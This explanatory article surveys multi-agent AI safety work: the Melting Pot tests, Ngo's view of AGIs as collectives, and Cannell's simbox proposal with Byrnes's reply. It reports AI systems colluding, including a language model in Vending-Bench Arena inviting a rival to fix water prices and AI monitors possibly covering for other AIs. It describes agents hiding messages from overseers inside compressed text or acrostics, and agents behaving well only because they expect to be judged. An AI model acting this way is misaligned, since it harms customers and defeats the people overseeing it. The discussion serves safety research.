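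A researcher trains a group of agents on one of the suite's games, then tests some of them alongside unfamiliar background agents that DeepMind trained separately. In some tests the researcher's agents are a minority that must fit in with the background agents' habits, and in others they are the majority. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, covering social dilemmas, reciprocity and the division of labour. Using trained agents in the tests saved people from designing each situation by hand. The tests revealed weaknesses that were not apparent from the agents' training scores.

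Melting Pot scores a researcher's agents by their average reward. In a social dilemma, an agent placed in a cooperative group can raise that score by exploiting the others, so a high score shows social skill but not necessarily good motives. Ngo also doubted simple test worlds, where an agent may take the action that the designers labelled betrayal without understanding what others believe.

### Groups of agents and collusion

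Training agents to work well together also makes them more capable as a group. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo points out that chimpanzees lost control of their future to millions of humans who shared a culture, rather than to any one clever human. Even if developers trained only one general AI, they would probably create a group, since they could copy it many times and have the copies share what they learned.

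Ngo compares such a group with a single system that can do the same intellectual work. A group might be easier to understand, because its members have to communicate in a common language, and designers could limit how much they send. Its members may also have conflicting goals, which would make the group less effective at pursuing any one of them. But a group could be harder to retrain, since it is hard to tell which member was responsible for a joint result. Competition within the group could also push it towards dangerous behaviour, just as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Ngo thinks the danger depends mainly on how the members are trained, and that it is unclear whether a group or a single system trained the same way would be safer.

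A commenter argued that limiting communication could make agents' messages harder to understand. Agents with little room for messages would compress them, and well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone without the key. Even if the agents had to use plain English, they could hide a second message in the first letters of the words.

Cooperation between agents can come at other people's expense. Suppose the two herders are sellers instead, so that holding back means keeping prices high and overgrazing means undercutting the rival. The same inequality penalty would now protect a cartel, because it compares the sellers' rewards with each other and leaves out the customers. Something similar has already happened without training for cooperation, when a language model in Vending-Bench Arena invited a competitor to fix the price of water. A disposition to cooperate could also lead AI systems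 that monitor other AI systems to cover for them.

Including people's interests in the reward would deal with the cartel, but designers would have to anticipate everyone the agents might affect. The problem may also arise before any single system is generally intelligent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability could first appear in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills, and that researchers have paid far too little attention to safeguards for this case.

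### The simbox

Jacob Cannell's proposal uses simulated societies mainly to test agents' motives. His 2022 post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (informally, "LOVE in a simbox is all you need") describes a "simbox", a closed simulated world whose inhabitants don't know they are in a simulation. Empowerment here means having many future options.

Cannell thinks an intelligent agent must first seek its own empowerment, because this drives it to explore and learn. As it learns to predict other agents, it forms a model of what they want. The designers then connect that model to the agent's own motives, so it gradually switches from empowering itself to empowering others. The difficulty is finding the model in a network that has organised itself. Cannell believes evolution solved a similar problem with crude innate detectors. For instance, babies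 are born with something like a smiley-face detector, which is enough to identify the more sophisticated face recognition that the brain learns later. Designers could make such a detector by locating the model of other agents' wishes in an earlier AI system and reusing it.

A full test would go roughly like this:

1. The designers write a world without computers or modern science, in which magic takes the place of technology.
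2. Agents grow up there, learn a language, and cooperate and compete to survive.
3. Human judges watch from outside, inspect the agents' thoughts and score how altruistic they are. The scores never reach the agents, so the agents can't learn to please the judges.
4. One agent eventually gains enormous power. It can give up its own life to revive and empower all the others, or it can keep permanent power at their expense.

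The designers could also show the defeated agents the worlds that different winners created and let them choose where to live again. The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would be at least as rich as Minecraft. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a separate appeal for a large open-source simbox, argues that such a simbox would give researchers unlimited attempts to test alignment techniques.

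Cannell himself raises the objection that an agent that believes its life is a test, with a reward afterwards, has a selfish reason to behave well. The designers would then have to keep ideas of divine judgement out of the simulated world, or have its gods judge something unrelated to altruism. He admits that human societies have repeatedly come up with such ideas, but takes some encouragement from Confucianism and Greek philosophy.

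In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes accepts much of Cannell's plan but expects human social instincts to be more complicated than Cannell does, with perhaps 30 innate reactions where Cannell might expect five. He also expects that the goal an agent acquires will differ from the one its designers intended. He worries even about a perfect result, because an AI system that wants people to have as many options as possible has no reason to want them to use up those options on friendship or beauty. It might replace friendship with a more efficient system of contracts, and also remove people's desire for friends. Cannell replied that the system could aim to empower people by a fixed date, such as 2048, and not care how they used their power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem he had raised.

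Another reader thought the project would take too long, because agents without access to human writing would need years of simulated life, and a competitor could release an untested system in the meantime. Cannell estimated that an agent needs the equivalent of about 20 years of experience. Parallel training could compress this a hundredfold, to around ten weeks per run, though he expects to need many runs.

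Excluding human writing is now a larger obstacle than the time. The most capable current systems learned from the internet, which contains a lot of material about computers, simulations and tests of AI. Cannell wrote that knowledge of the simulation could spoil the test, and that nobody should attempt it with a system trained on such material. He wants to test designs, not individual agents, so developers could still train a successful design on human text afterwards. But he also argues that minds of similar design differ mainly because of what they learn from. If he is right, an agent that gave up its life for others in a simulated world of magic would be uncertain evidence of how an agent with the same design would behave after learning from the internet.
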